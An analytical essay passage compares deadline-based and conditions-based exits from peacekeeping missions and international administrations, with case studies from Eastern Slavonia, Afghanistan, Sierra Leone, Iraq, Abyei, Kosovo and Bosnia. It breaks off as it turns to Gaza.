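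### Eastern Slavonia, 1996 to 1998

Across the border in Croatia, a UN administration did end on time. Eastern Slavonia, a strip of land along the Danube, was the last part of Croatia held by rebel Serbs after the Croatian army retook the others in 1995. In November of that year, the government and the local Serbs signed the Basic Agreement, which asked the UN to govern the region during its return to Croatian rule. According to the United Nations' *Brief Chronology*, the agreement allowed twelve months, or up to two years if either party asked. The mission began on 15 January 1996 with about 5,000 troops and ran for the full two years.

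As its end date approached, the mission was not clearly ready to leave. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Situation in Croatia* (June 1997) described the merging of institutions as nearly complete but found that the reintegration of the people had "hardly begun". Serbs trying to return to their homes elsewhere in Croatia had met violence, and Croatian officials had repeatedly missed deadlines or hindered their own government from keeping its promises. Croatia nevertheless wanted the UN to hand over power at once, while the local Serbs wanted it to stay, with its powers intact, until the last permitted day.

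The head of the mission, the Transitional Administrator, responded with a two-phase exit plan. He would first hand most of the civil administration to Croatian ministries, at a pace that depended on how well Croatia reassured the Serbs, while keeping the right to overrule them. If Croatia performed well, it would then receive the remaining powers, including control of the police. The Council endorsed the gradual handover in July 1997 and extended the mission to 15 January 1998, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UNTAES and of Military Observers in Prevlaka* (1997). Poor conduct by Croatia could therefore slow the handover but not extend the mission past that date.

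This date held when the Bosnian ones did not, and Simonovic and Nimac (1999), in *UNTAES*, gave much of the credit to the political settlement that preceded the mission. Everyone involved had accepted that the region would be part of Croatia and knew that the Croatian army could take it by force if the UN failed. Simonovic's account of these incentives is convincing, but he was Croatia's ambassador to the UN, so his praise for his government's diligence should be discounted somewhat. The June report is a useful corrective to it.

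Neither side could gain by waiting for the UN to leave and then fighting. Croatia was going to receive the region anyway, and a war would have killed Croatians and ended the country's hopes of closer ties with Europe. The Serbs would be weaker once the UN left, and Yugoslavia showed no wish to rescue them, so in the calculation above their chance of winning after withdrawal was close to zero. The Administrator could press Croatia by offering to speed up the handover, and press the Serbs by threatening to leave early. Simonovic and Nimac regarded that threat as one of the keys to the mission's success.

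The approaching date may have helped too. A second report, issued in December (United Nations, 1997), noted that Croatian cooperation had improved in practically every key area by late November, after a "major effort" that began in October. This fits the idea that people work harder as a deadline nears. But the Council had also publicly pressed Croatia to do better that October, so the improvement cannot be credited to the date alone.

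When the mission closed, neither Serbs nor Croats had much confidence in the local police, and Croatia had not removed the legal obstacles that kept people from recovering their homes. The Secretary-General warned that without continued international involvement the closure might come to look premature. He recommended it anyway, citing the cost of staying and the completion of the mission's main functions. Croatia had asked for UN police to remain, and he proposed leaving 180 police monitors for up to nine months. By May 1998 only about 15,000 of the roughly 80,000 Croats who had been driven out had returned to the region, according to Simonovic and Nimac. The UN kept to the end date partly because it was willing to call the mission a success with many of the Basic Agreement's promises unfulfilled.

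### Afghanistan, 2009 to 2021

The dates that American presidents announced for Afghanistan did not all mean the same thing. In December 2009 Barack Obama sent 30,000 more troops and said that they would begin to come home in July 2011, at a pace that would depend on conditions. He argued that without a time frame there would be no urgency in working with the Afghan government. In November 2010 NATO leaders agreed that Afghan forces should lead the fighting throughout the country by the end of 2014.

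In May 2014 Obama announced a near-complete withdrawal by the end of 2016, with only a small force based at the embassy to remain. He abandoned that plan in October 2015, shortly after the Taliban briefly captured the city of Kunduz, and about 8,400 troops were still in Afghanistan when he left office. In August 2017 Donald Trump rejected timetables altogether and said that decisions would depend on conditions on the ground.

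The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008, criticized the whole sequence. Its report *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) blamed "ever-changing and politically driven milestones" for making it harder to set realistic goals, and pointed out that building a self-sustaining army in South Korea had taken decades. The United States projected that the Afghan air force would not be able to sustain itself until at least 2030, so every departure date Washington announced fell well before the Afghans could have managed alone.

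Switching from fixed dates to conditions in 2017 did not solve this problem. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces were regaining territory. But those forces were getting more American help and were no closer to fighting on their own.

In February 2020 the United States again set a date for leaving Afghanistan. It signed an agreement in Doha promising to withdraw completely by May 2021 if the Taliban kept several commitments, which included ending attacks on American and coalition forces, as the NZ Herald reported. The Afghan government was not a party. The withdrawal was formally conditional, but it did not first require a peace settlement or an Afghan army that could survive alone.

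In the illustration above, with fourteen months to go, waiting would be worth 32 to the rebels, compared with 10 for fighting at once. The Taliban did even better because they could avoid attacking the Americans while continuing to fight the Afghan army. The United States also sharply reduced its airstrikes after signing, which reduced the Taliban's losses while they waited.

The insurgents planned for the American departure while the Afghan government refused to expect it, which was close to the worst case for Afghanistan. President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle dismissed an early warning that the Americans were about to leave, and Afghan leaders realised only four months before the withdrawal that their military lacked a working supply system, according to WLRN (2022). They had seen earlier dates slip, which may partly explain their disbelief.

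In April 2021 Joe Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan by 11 September, a date he later brought forward to 31 August. Military leaders had advised keeping about 2,500 there. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft began to leave in May, and units in the field ran short of ammunition and food. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American soldiers had left.

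*SIGAR Releases Interim Report on Collapse of Afghan Security Forces* (Klehm 2022) reports that SIGAR's first account, in May 2022, identified the decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the largest single factor in the collapse. That finding doesn't establish the effect of announcing a date, because a secret withdrawal would also have taken away the aircraft and the mechanics. The public date's additional effect was mainly psychological. SIGAR found that the Doha agreement left soldiers feeling abandoned, and the Taliban used negotiated surrenders to take one district after another. Much of this evidence comes from interviews after the defeat with people who had reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, and the Pentagon disputed some of the conclusions.

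According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), several former senior American officials told inspectors that success on the scale Washington had wanted may never have been achievable. If they were right, a later date would have delayed the collapse, but no deadline or benchmark could have prevented it. The case for staying would then depend on what each further year was worth to Afghans and what it cost.

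### The evidence beyond these three cases

Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia and Afghanistan differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a deadline. Only Eastern Slavonia had a settled political future, and Afghanistan was still at war. The dates were also set differently. The parties agreed on a maximum term in Eastern Slavonia, while Clinton chose both dates for Bosnia with Congress in mind. The three cases do show that a mission can end on a fixed date when nobody strong enough to restart the war would gain from its departure, but they offer little evidence that setting a date will create that situation.

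Stambaugh examined seven UN missions of the 1990s, each with at least 1,000 troops. He found some kind of deadline in six and judged that it had sped up progress in four: Cambodia, Mozambique, Haiti and the Central African Republic. In Somalia, a deadline allowed the UN to end a mission that had already failed. His best example is Mozambique, where the Security Council pressed the parties to agree to elections in October 1994, imposed a timetable for the steps before them, and closed the mission soon after the vote.

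Stambaugh's sample is biased in favour of deadlines, however. He included only missions that had closed by the end of 2000, which excluded any that had run past their deadlines and were still open. In several of the successful missions, the deadline was also tied to an election, which gave local politicians something to compete for and the UN a natural moment to leave, as a calendar date alone would not. The Council may also have found it easier to keep to a date where the parties were already cooperating, as Stambaugh acknowledged they were in the Central African Republic.

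He considered that mission the clearest example of the Council managing an exit well. The Council had refused regional requests for another extension and closed the mission in February 2000, and he thought the calm that followed showed the decision was right. His paper is dated 21 May 2001. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup in the capital, Bangui, and in March 2003 a rebel general captured the city.

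## Conditions-based exits

The Council left the Central African Republic on a date it had chosen, which was no evidence that the country was ready. A conditions-based exit should avoid that problem, because the mission stays until the stated conditions hold. Clinton turned to this approach in Bosnia in late 1997, and the Council moved in the same direction. In *UN Transitions*, a review of thirty years of Council practice for the United Nations University, Day (2020) found that mandates of the 1990s typically gave dates for drawdown but little guidance on conditions. Benchmarks became common in the following decade, as mandates grew longer and more complex.

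### What the argument assumes

The case for conditions depends on five claims:

1. Planners can name in advance the conditions under which peace will last without the mission.
2. Someone can measure whether those conditions hold.
3. The mission, the local parties or both can bring them about.
4. Whoever judges the results will do so truthfully.
5. The body that can end the mission will act on the judgement.

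A mission's benchmarks will not deliver a well-timed exit if any one of these five claims is false for that mission. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan is more likely to fail than to work even though each assumption is reasonable. At 90% each, the chance rises to 59%. The claims are not fully independent, since a united Council probably makes both honest judgement and prompt action more likely.

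Necessary conditions for peace, such as a police force that people do not fear, are fairly easy to name, but a sufficient set is much harder to name. The Council can use a list of necessary conditions to judge that it is too early to leave, but not that leaving is safe. According to Day, nearly 60 per cent of the conflicts that had ended in the early 2000s started again within five years, so a good list would have to identify the minority of cases in which peace lasted.

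Even with good indicators, the Council can only observe a country while peacekeepers are there, but it wants to know how the country will behave after they leave. If a town with a UN battalion is quiet, the local police may be doing well, or the battalion may be doing their work for them.

Some conditions are also beyond a mission's power to create. In Eastern Slavonia, the pace of the handover depended on Croatia's ability to reassure the local Serbs. Day calls that condition highly subjective and says better relations between the two groups were well beyond what the mission could deliver. The condition did little damage because the mission had a final date. Without one, the UN might have stayed for as long as Serbs and Croats distrusted each other.

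The people best placed to judge progress usually have a stake in the answer. A mission's staff are reporting on their own work, and a government that wants its soldiers home has a reason to conclude that the job is done. Even an honest judgement may not affect decisions about the mission. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) found that benchmarks and strategic reviews had informed some of the Council's decisions on missions, but that members had made others on political grounds.

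### Two uses of a benchmark

A mission can usually leave once its benchmarks are met, and it stays if progress is slow. The Council can also make failure to progress the trigger for departure, which warns the local parties that they will lose the mission if they don't do their part. This is attractive where a mission has become a comfortable substitute for a settlement, because under the usual arrangement the parties can keep it indefinitely by doing nothing.

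The threat to withdraw a mission if a benchmark is missed works only on parties that want the mission to stay. Suppose a government values keeping the mission at *V*, would lose *C* by meeting the benchmark, and thinks the Council will carry out the threat with probability *p*. It gains by complying only if *pV* is greater than *C*. A government that does not want the mission to stay has a *V* of zero or less, so the threat gives it no reason to comply and may give it a reason not to. If the benchmark requires two governments to act together, the one that values the mission less can cause both to fail.

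The threat also falls partly on civilians near the front line, who may value the mission far more than either government does but cannot meet the benchmark themselves. Slow progress often means that they need more protection. If the Council applied both rules to the same mission, the mission would leave after either success or failure, and would stay only while the parties were making some progress but not enough.

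### Abyei

Sudan and South Sudan both claim Abyei, an oil-producing area on their border. UN peacekeepers have been there since 2011. On 14 November 2025, the UN Security Council renewed their mandate for a year in Resolution 2802 and for the first time tied the mission's future to progress by the two governments, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN extends peacekeeping mission in Abyei for another year*.

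According to Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025), the United States, which drafts the Council's texts on Abyei, first proposed making renewal depend on completing benchmarks. China, Russia and a group of three African members and Guyana strongly opposed this. Britain was willing to use benchmarks to hold the two governments to account, but not as a condition for keeping the mission.

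The final text asked Sudan and South Sudan to do three things:

- urge all unauthorised armed forces to leave Abyei, and take the steps needed to demilitarise it
- resume meetings of the Joint Political and Security Mechanism, the body in which they discuss security, and keep a record of them
- set up a joint police service for the area

The Council stated its intention to "withdraw or reconfigure" the mission if there was no substantial progress, and reaffirmed that it would make any decision about the mission itself. The resolution therefore did not make exit automatic, and it did not define "substantial".

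Pakistan and Russia, which abstained along with China, objected that the mission's future now depended on events outside its control. They were right, but the objection is partly beside the point, because the benchmarks were supposed to put pressure on the governments rather than assess the peacekeepers. A more serious problem is that the governments did not control everything either. One of the unauthorised forces in Abyei was the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. That may be why the governments were asked only to "urge" some forces to leave, which they could do by issuing a statement.

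For months there was little sign of progress. In April 2026 South Sudan wrote to the Secretary-General to highlight its efforts (United Nations 2026). But its soldiers and police were still in southern Abyei without authorisation, and a senior United Nations official told the Council at the next briefing that the joint bodies had not met. The mission counted 196 security incidents and 58 deaths over the reporting period, a significant increase.

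In August the two governments held their first formal security talks since January 2023. The warning may have helped, since the Secretary-General's assessment of the benchmarks was due at the end of that month, but a meeting was also the easiest of the three things to deliver. Then the violence grew worse. Global Issues' *Abyei* (2026) reported that clashes in and around a market killed 124 people in September, and that drone strikes, the first in Abyei, killed at least 30 in October. Even so, recorded incidents were down about 32 per cent from a year earlier. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's head of peacekeeping, told the Council that the conditions for any major change to the mission "do not yet exist".

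On 13 November 2026 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 2838, which extended the mandate of its mission in Abyei to 15 November 2027. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution kept the ceilings of 3,250 troops and 640 police, according to ABC Color's *La ONU prorroga por un año su misión en Abyei* (2026). Pakistan, which had previously abstained, voted in favour, but its deputy United Nations ambassador repeated that decisions on the mission should depend on security on the ground and the needs of civilians.

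The Council also kept the link to progress and made the benchmarks more detailed. According to the American account in Alwihda Info's *Abyei : l'ONU prolonge l'UNISFA et durcit les exigences* (2026), the two governments must negotiate regularly on Abyei's final status and speed up the creation of the police service. South Sudan must withdraw its forces from the south on a set timetable, Sudan's army must not operate in the area, and the RSF must leave entirely. Russia, however, said the drafters had removed some deadlines it considered unrealistic. South Sudan complained that nobody had consulted it and that extra milestones might be hard to put into practice.

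The Council thus did not carry out its threat, though it did not quite break its word, since there had been progress on one of the three benchmarks. Sudan and South Sudan may reasonably conclude that a few meetings a year will be enough. But the mission could also end whatever the resolution says about benchmarks. Its mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, so the United States can end the mission with a veto. In 2025 the United States signalled that it would veto the renewal of the Lebanon mission unless the text set an end date. The two governments therefore mainly have to estimate how long the United States will keep allowing renewals.

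Neither government has yet shown that it would give up much to keep the peacekeepers. Three days after the vote, groups from northern Abyei petitioned the UN against South Sudan's plan to hold elections in the territory in February 2027 (Ncube 2026, *Sudanese Groups Protest Abyei Election Plan*). An election run by one claimant would be hard to reconcile with negotiations over which country Abyei belongs to.

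### Sierra Leone, 2002 to 2005

Sierra Leone is the usual example of a conditions-based exit that worked. In May 2000, early in the UN mission there, Revolutionary United Front rebels took about 500 peacekeepers hostage, and Britain sent troops to stop the capital, Freetown, from falling. The Security Council then expanded the mission to about 17,500 soldiers, the largest UN force at the time. By January 2002 more than 70,000 fighters had disarmed and the government had declared the war over. Peaceful elections followed in May.

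In September 2002 Kofi Annan proposed withdrawing the UN mission in Sierra Leone in stages, and the Security Council backed the first phases in Resolution 1436. The central benchmark was whether the country's army and police could take over security. The UN also monitored the reintegration of former fighters, the return of government officials to the provinces, and state control of the diamond fields that had paid for much of the war. It treated the fighting in neighbouring Liberia as a separate risk to the plan.

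| Stage | Planned number of troops |
|---|---|
| Early 2002, before the drawdown | about 17,500 |
| Mid-2003 | 13,000 |
| December 2004 | 5,000 |
| End of February 2005 | 3,250 |
| End of December 2005 | none |

The UN mission in Sierra Leone was originally due to finish by December 2004. Early that year, the UN judged that the police and army would not be ready, and the Security Council agreed to keep a smaller force into 2005. The police were still recruiting towards their pre-war strength of about 9,500. The country had made substantial progress on other benchmarks. Official diamond exports, for instance, rose from about $10 million in 2000 to more than $120 million in 2004. The last peacekeepers left in December 2005, a civilian UN office took over in January 2006, and the country has not returned to civil war.

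Staging the withdrawal softened its effects and also tested the police. The mission handed over security one region at a time, ending with Freetown and the surrounding area in September 2004. Each handover showed how the police coped without foreign troops beside them, while enough peacekeepers remained elsewhere in the country to return if the police failed. Staged withdrawal is the best practical way to judge a country's readiness while a mission is still there, but it is less useful against an opponent willing to wait for the last stage.

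Sierra Leone's government faced no strong opponent as the UN withdrew. The rebels' leader, Foday Sankoh, was in custody from 2000 and died in 2003, and their party won no seats in the 2002 election. Charles Taylor, the Liberian president who had armed them, went into exile in August 2003, and the UN soon had a force of up to 15,000 in neighboring Liberia. Britain was training Sierra Leone's army and had shown that it would send troops in an emergency. The government wanted the UN to stay until it was ready, and the permanent members of the Security Council did not seriously disagree over the country.

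With all of that in place, a competent withdrawal on fixed dates might also have worked. The benchmarks still mattered, because they gave the Council a reason to add a year when the police were behind schedule. But the plan always included a target date and the extension was short, so Sierra Leone is better evidence for adjusting a timetable to conditions than for doing without one.

### The eighteen benchmarks for Iraq

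The American benchmarks for Iraq are a useful test of judgement because two institutions assessed the same list within a few months of each other. In January 2007 President George W. Bush sent more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq, known as the surge, and said he would hold the Iraqi government to its promises. Congress tried to impose a timetable for withdrawal, which Bush vetoed on 1 May. Later that month it passed a law listing eighteen benchmarks instead.

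Roughly half of the benchmarks for Iraq were political. They required the country to review its constitution, pass a law on sharing oil revenue, and let more former members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party hold public jobs. Most of the others concerned security, such as sending three army brigades to Baghdad and reducing sectarian violence. One required the government to spend $10 billion on reconstruction.

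In July the White House reported satisfactory progress on eight benchmarks, unsatisfactory progress on eight and mixed progress on two. In September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that Iraq had met three, partly met four and failed to meet eleven. Ten days later, the White House raised its count of satisfactory benchmarks to nine.

| Benchmark | White House, July 2007 | GAO, September 2007 |
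|---|---|---|
| Joint security stations across Baghdad | satisfactory | met |
| Three Iraqi brigades for Baghdad | satisfactory | partly met |
| $10 billion for reconstruction | satisfactory | partly met |
| Review of the constitution | satisfactory | not met |
| Law on sharing oil revenue | unsatisfactory | not met |

The law itself, rather than White House bias, explains much of the gap between the two assessments. It required the president to judge whether Iraq was making satisfactory progress *towards* each benchmark, and the GAO to judge whether Iraq had *met* it. The two institutions largely agreed about where Iraq was doing better but disagreed about how much progress was enough. All seven benchmarks that the GAO rated as met or partly met were among the eight that the White House had rated satisfactory in July. The eighth was the constitutional review, which a committee had begun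 but not finished.

The choice of judge still mattered, because "satisfactory progress" is a loose standard. In September, the White House counted a ninth benchmark, on former Baathists, after Iraqi leaders had agreed on a draft law that parliament had not passed. The auditors had a clearer question but also used some discretion. They added a "partly met" category and counted the benchmark on security stations as met with 32 of the planned 34 in place. The executive complained that a pass-or-fail test hid real progress, which was a fair objection for a law that was three months old. The two sides also disagreed about whether sectarian violence had fallen, a dispute over the evidence as well as the standard.

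Neither verdict changed policy. On 13 September, a day before his second report, Bush announced that American combat brigades would fall from twenty to fifteen by the following July. He credited security gains, but the army would have struggled to sustain the larger force for longer anyway. Opponents of the war cited the GAO's findings, but a Senate proposal to require withdrawal won only 47 of the 60 votes it needed. The law had made some aid to Iraq depend on progress, but the president could waive that condition, and the law did not tie troop numbers to the results.

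Violence fell steeply over the next year while several political benchmarks remained unmet, so the list was also a poor guide to when security would improve. Iraq's parliament passed some of the laws in 2008. The United States eventually withdrew by a fixed deadline instead of waiting for the benchmarks to be met. An agreement with the Iraqi government in November 2008 required all American troops to leave by the end of 2011, and they did, although Iraq still had no law on sharing oil revenue.

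### Advice to the Security Council

Two of the eleven recommendations in Day's review address these weaknesses. He advises the Council to build a mission's exit into its first mandate and to set clear, achievable benchmarks along with the necessary conditions for withdrawal.

If the Security Council plans the exit at the start, its members have to say what the mission is for before it has staff, contractors and a budget to defend, and the local parties know what they are agreeing to. But benchmarks written at the start will need revision, because the Council knows least about the country then. The first mandate for Abyei, in 2011, could hardly have included a benchmark on the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which did not yet exist.

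Achievable benchmarks would largely solve the problem of asking a mission for things it cannot deliver, but the things it can deliver are often not the ones that keep the peace. A mission can train 500 police officers on schedule, while peace may depend on whether a defeated general accepts the next election. Day observes that more ambitious mandates tend to have less viable exit strategies. A modest mandate makes leaving easier, but partly because it takes less account of what will happen afterwards. The Council could reasonably accept that if it says openly that the mission has finished its own tasks and that the peace may still fail.

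Day recommends that independent strategic reviews, focused on risk, assess the conditions for exit. The Iraqi case suggests that the Council should also write down the standard before the review begins, because the same facts can pass a test of "making progress" and fail a test of "met".

Even carefully drafted benchmarks do not make the Council act on the result. It could commit itself in advance with a trigger clause of the kind Galbraith describes, which would close the mission without a further vote. Members rejected something close to this in 2025, when they insisted that any decision on Abyei remain their own. They had a good reason, since an automatic exit under that resolution would have removed the peacekeepers because two governments had failed to act. A clause triggered only by success would avoid that danger but leave a mission in place for as long as the parties did nothing.

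## End-state criteria where outsiders hold the powers of government

An international administration must give its powers to somebody before it can leave, whereas Sierra Leone had its own government throughout the UN's withdrawal, and that government stayed in place afterwards. An administration's exit conditions must therefore specify who will receive its powers and when the recipient is fit to use them. The administrators usually have a large say in that judgement, although it is also an assessment of their own work. In some territories, there is no agreement on which state the recipient will belong to.

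Richard Caplan, an Oxford political scientist, compared the administrations of Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor in *International Governance of War-Torn Territories* (2005). He treats exit as a process of transferring authority, which can begin years before the last foreign officials leave, and he puts great weight on whether everyone knows the territory's political future. Administrators could plan backwards from a known outcome in Eastern Slavonia and East Timor, but not in Kosovo. A known outcome makes an exit easier to plan, but East Timor still had a violent crisis four years after independence.

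Caplan's edited volume *Exit Strategies and State Building* (2012) puts international administrations alongside colonial rule and military occupation. The comparison is uncomfortable for the UN but apt, because in each case foreigners decided when the people they governed were ready to govern themselves.

In *You, the People* (2004), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that it is misleading to call an international administration locally owned, since outsiders take over because they think local leaders cannot govern or cannot be trusted to. He thought an administration should end with local control, and that until then the administrators should admit that they hold the power and answer for how they use it. If exit criteria require evidence that local politicians will use power well before they are given any, administrators cannot get the best evidence, which is how those politicians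 behave once they have it.

### The administrator as judge of its own exit

An honest administrator can still stay too long. Suppose it assigns a loss of 9 to leaving too early, mostly because it would be blamed for the violence that followed, and a loss of 1 to staying an unnecessary extra year. If *p* is the probability that the territory is ready, the expected loss is 9(1 − *p*) from leaving and *p* from staying, so leaving is better for the administrator only when *p* is above 90%. A resident who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would want the administrator to leave when *p* is above 50%.

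Residents will also disagree with each other. A minority that expects attacks may want to be 99% sure that the police and courts will work before the outsiders leave, while a majority that wants independence may settle for 30%. The same evidence about police and courts can therefore justify both staying and leaving, and the choice of who judges it determines whose potential losses count.

### Kosovo's eight standards

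In April 2002, with the territory's final status still undecided, the head of UNMIK, Michael Steiner, told the Security Council that Kosovo should reach a set of standards before anyone discussed status, a policy that became known as "standards before status". UNMIK's *Standards* lists the eight fields:

- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people, and the rights of communities
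- the economy
- property rights, including cultural heritage
- dialogue between Pristina and Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civilian emergency service made up largely of former guerrillas

In January 2003 UNMIK insisted that Kosovo meet all eight benchmarks before status talks could begin. Mustafa (2003), in *Kosovo*, reported from Pristina that this infuriated Kosovo Albanians, who made up about nine-tenths of the population. Nearly all of them wanted independence, and they now had to meet criteria set by foreigners before they could even discuss it.

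In December 2003 UNMIK and Kosovo's provisional government published a document that divided the eight fields into 109 goals. An implementation plan then listed the actions each goal required and who was responsible for them. UNMIK would send the Council regular technical assessments, and a general review would follow around mid-2005. Some goals were easy to check, such as the adoption of a law, but others described a whole society in which people of every ethnic group could travel and work without fear. Nobody had specified how many of the 109 goals would be enough, or whether a better economy could make up for a poor record on returns.

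The review date did not guarantee a decision. In UNMIK's *SRSG's speech at the launch of the "Standards for Kosovo"* (2003), Steiner's successor, Harri Holkeri, said there was "nothing inevitable" about one. The UN Security Council heard the same month that there was no deadline and that status talks would not start automatically on the review date.

Kosovo's politicians also controlled only part of what UNMIK was testing. UNMIK still ran the police and the courts, so it would have been partly responsible for a poor result on the rule of law. The dialogue with Belgrade needed Serbia's cooperation, but Serbia opposed independence and had a good reason to let Kosovo fail.

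On 17 March 2004, after news reports blamed Serbs for the drowning of Albanian children, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died in two days and about 4,000 fled their homes. Kosovo had clearly failed to meet the standards on freedom of movement and minority rights, but UNMIK still published its implementation plan two weeks later.

The riots nevertheless brought status talks closer. Kofi Annan sent Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to examine what had gone wrong, and Eide reported that summer that "standards before status" lacked credibility. He advised UNMIK to focus on a few priorities and prepare for status talks.

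Annan then asked Eide to carry out the 2005 review. In his summary, reproduced in Kosova Report's *A Comprehensive Review of the Situation in Kosovo* (2005), Eide said he had also used the review "to seek progress on the ground", so he was trying to improve the results he was assessing. In October he reported that Kosovo had met the standards only unevenly and that the situation for building a multi-ethnic society was "grim". He still recommended talks because "there will not be any good moment" for them, as Scoop's *Kosovo* reported. Annan accepted the recommendation. By late November Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, was visiting Kosovo and Serbia as the UN's envoy for the talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

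Western governments had announced the 2005 review four months before the riots, but the riots probably affected its outcome. They convinced many diplomats that leaving Kosovo's status unresolved was more dangerous than opening talks, and these diplomats no longer saw a poor score on the standards as a reason to wait. UNMIK could enforce its conditions only while the governments supporting it were willing to keep running Kosovo.

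### Bosnia's five objectives and two conditions

Bosnia has had its own elected governments since 1996. The High Representative is above them and takes political guidance from the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations. Since December 1997 he has been able to impose laws and dismiss elected officials.

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin attacked these powers in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), which compared the High Representative with the British administrators of colonial India. They complained that an emergency power had become an ordinary way of making law. Bosnian politicians could leave unpopular decisions to a foreigner and then campaign against him, and their failure to decide became evidence that the country still needed him.

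Paddy Ashdown, High Representative in Bosnia from 2002 to 2006, defended his interventions as a way to break obstruction by nationalist parties. He could cite a single tax authority and the agreement to merge Bosnia's armies. Others made a more general case for long mandates. In *At War's End* (2004), Roland Paris argued that outsiders should build working institutions, which takes far longer than most missions allow, before pushing a country into competitive elections. James Dobbins and colleagues, in *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), concluded that a long stay does not guarantee success but an early departure ensures failure. Their seven cases, from postwar Germany to Afghanistan, are too few to show how long a mission needs to stay.

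Ashdown's successor, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, used the powers sparingly, and reform soon stalled. Defenders of the office take this as proof that Bosnia needed a strong High Representative, while critics reply that reforms which depended on one foreigner never had much local support. Nobody can show what Bosnian politicians would have done if the powers had lapsed in 2000. But the office has had more than twenty years since Knaus and Martin wrote, and the office itself reports that state institutions are getting weaker, so more time alone seems unlikely to help.

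The Steering Board first planned to close the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in June 2007, and then in June 2008. In February 2008 it replaced the end date with five objectives and two conditions, usually called "5+2". The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) hoped that explicit and achievable objectives would "focus domestic minds". Miroslav Lajčák, then High Representative, explained that the Board had picked the objectives from a long list of known priorities (OHR 2008).

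The table compares the Board's requirements, from the Peace Implementation Council (2008), with their status in OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026). Both halves of Bosnia claimed Brčko, a northern district, and an arbitration award made it self-governing.

| Requirement of February 2008 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Division of state property between levels of government | no progress |
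| Settlement of defence property | unresolved |
| Completion of the Brčko award | generally positive, with a dispute over Bosnian Serb government activity there |
| Fiscal sustainability | fragile; state budgets on time only five times in 25 years |
| Entrenchment of the rule of law | no progress on new laws for judges and courts |
| Signing of a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the European Union | met on 16 June 2008 |
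| Positive assessment by the Steering Board | not given |

The agreement with the EU is the only requirement that Bosnia has indisputably met. Around 2011, outside analysts also considered three of the five objectives complete, leaving only the two on property, but the office still reports all five as unfinished.

The rule-of-law objective shows how that can happen. In 2008 the Board said Bosnia would demonstrate the rule of law by adopting a war crimes strategy, a justice reform strategy, and a law on aliens and asylum, and Bosnia had adopted all three by the end of that year. Under the same heading, the OHR now discusses corruption, vacant seats on the Constitutional Court, and the refusal of Bosnian Serb authorities to obey that court. These are much better measures of the rule of law than the adoption of two strategies and a law, but a Bosnian politician who met the 2008 test could fairly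 complain that it was changed afterwards.

The final condition, a positive assessment based on "full compliance" with the Dayton agreement, leaves the Board almost complete discretion. The Board said in 2008 that compliance meant avoiding even rhetoric that threatened the agreement, so a secessionist speech could be enough to keep the office open.

State property is the hardest objective. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has ruled that only a state-level law can divide public land and other assets among the levels of government. The leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb half of the country, reject those rulings and want the office closed. In April the Republic of Srpska (2026) accused it of illegally ruling Bosnia by decree. RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026) reported that in October the entity's government asked the Security Council to discard 5+2 as illegitimate. Yet Milorad Dodik, the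 dominant Bosnian Serb politician, said on 3 December that he would never allow a law on state property, according to the Banja Luka broadcaster ATV. He instead proposed an agreement between the country's two halves and three main peoples.

Dodik thus wants the office closed but is refusing a law that would help close it. If Republika Srpska would lose land and forests under the law, closing the office may not be worth that loss to him, especially when he can hope that the United States will close it without any concession from him. Some Bosniak politicians have a reason to leave the list unfinished because they want to keep the office, which they see as protection against secession. The High Representative could in principle impose a property law himself, but the Board required Bosnian authorities to deliver the objectives, and an imposed law would be poor evidence that the country no longer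 needed his power to impose laws.

Christian Schmidt, the German who became High Representative in 2021, had hoped that the 5+2 agenda would be complete and the office closed by the end of his term, according to Karadza (2026), in *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*. Neither had happened when he announced his departure in May 2026. The Steering Board made his American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and aimed to choose a successor by 14 July, as Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026) reported. European members then rejected an Italian candidate whom the United States supported, and the Americans would not support a French candidate, according to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*.

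In October Crishock's office reported no progress on 5+2 over the previous six months, according to Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026). When the United Nations Security Council discussed Bosnia at the end of the month, most members backed the office, while Russia and China again questioned why it still existed. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, had also questioned it in May, saying that after thirty years the office was not useful and Bosnia needed a new initiative, according to tportal's *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*. Mondo's *Krišok poručio*, a report on the Board's December meeting, says Crishock promised to exercise his full mandate until members agreed on a successor.

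### The exit terms for Gaza

Security Council Resolution 2803 of November 2025, which endorsed Donald Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza, combined an end date with conditions. The Council welcomed the Board of Peace, an American-led body, as a transitional administration and authorised an International Stabilization Force to work under the Board's guidance. A committee of Palestinian technocrats would handle daily administration.

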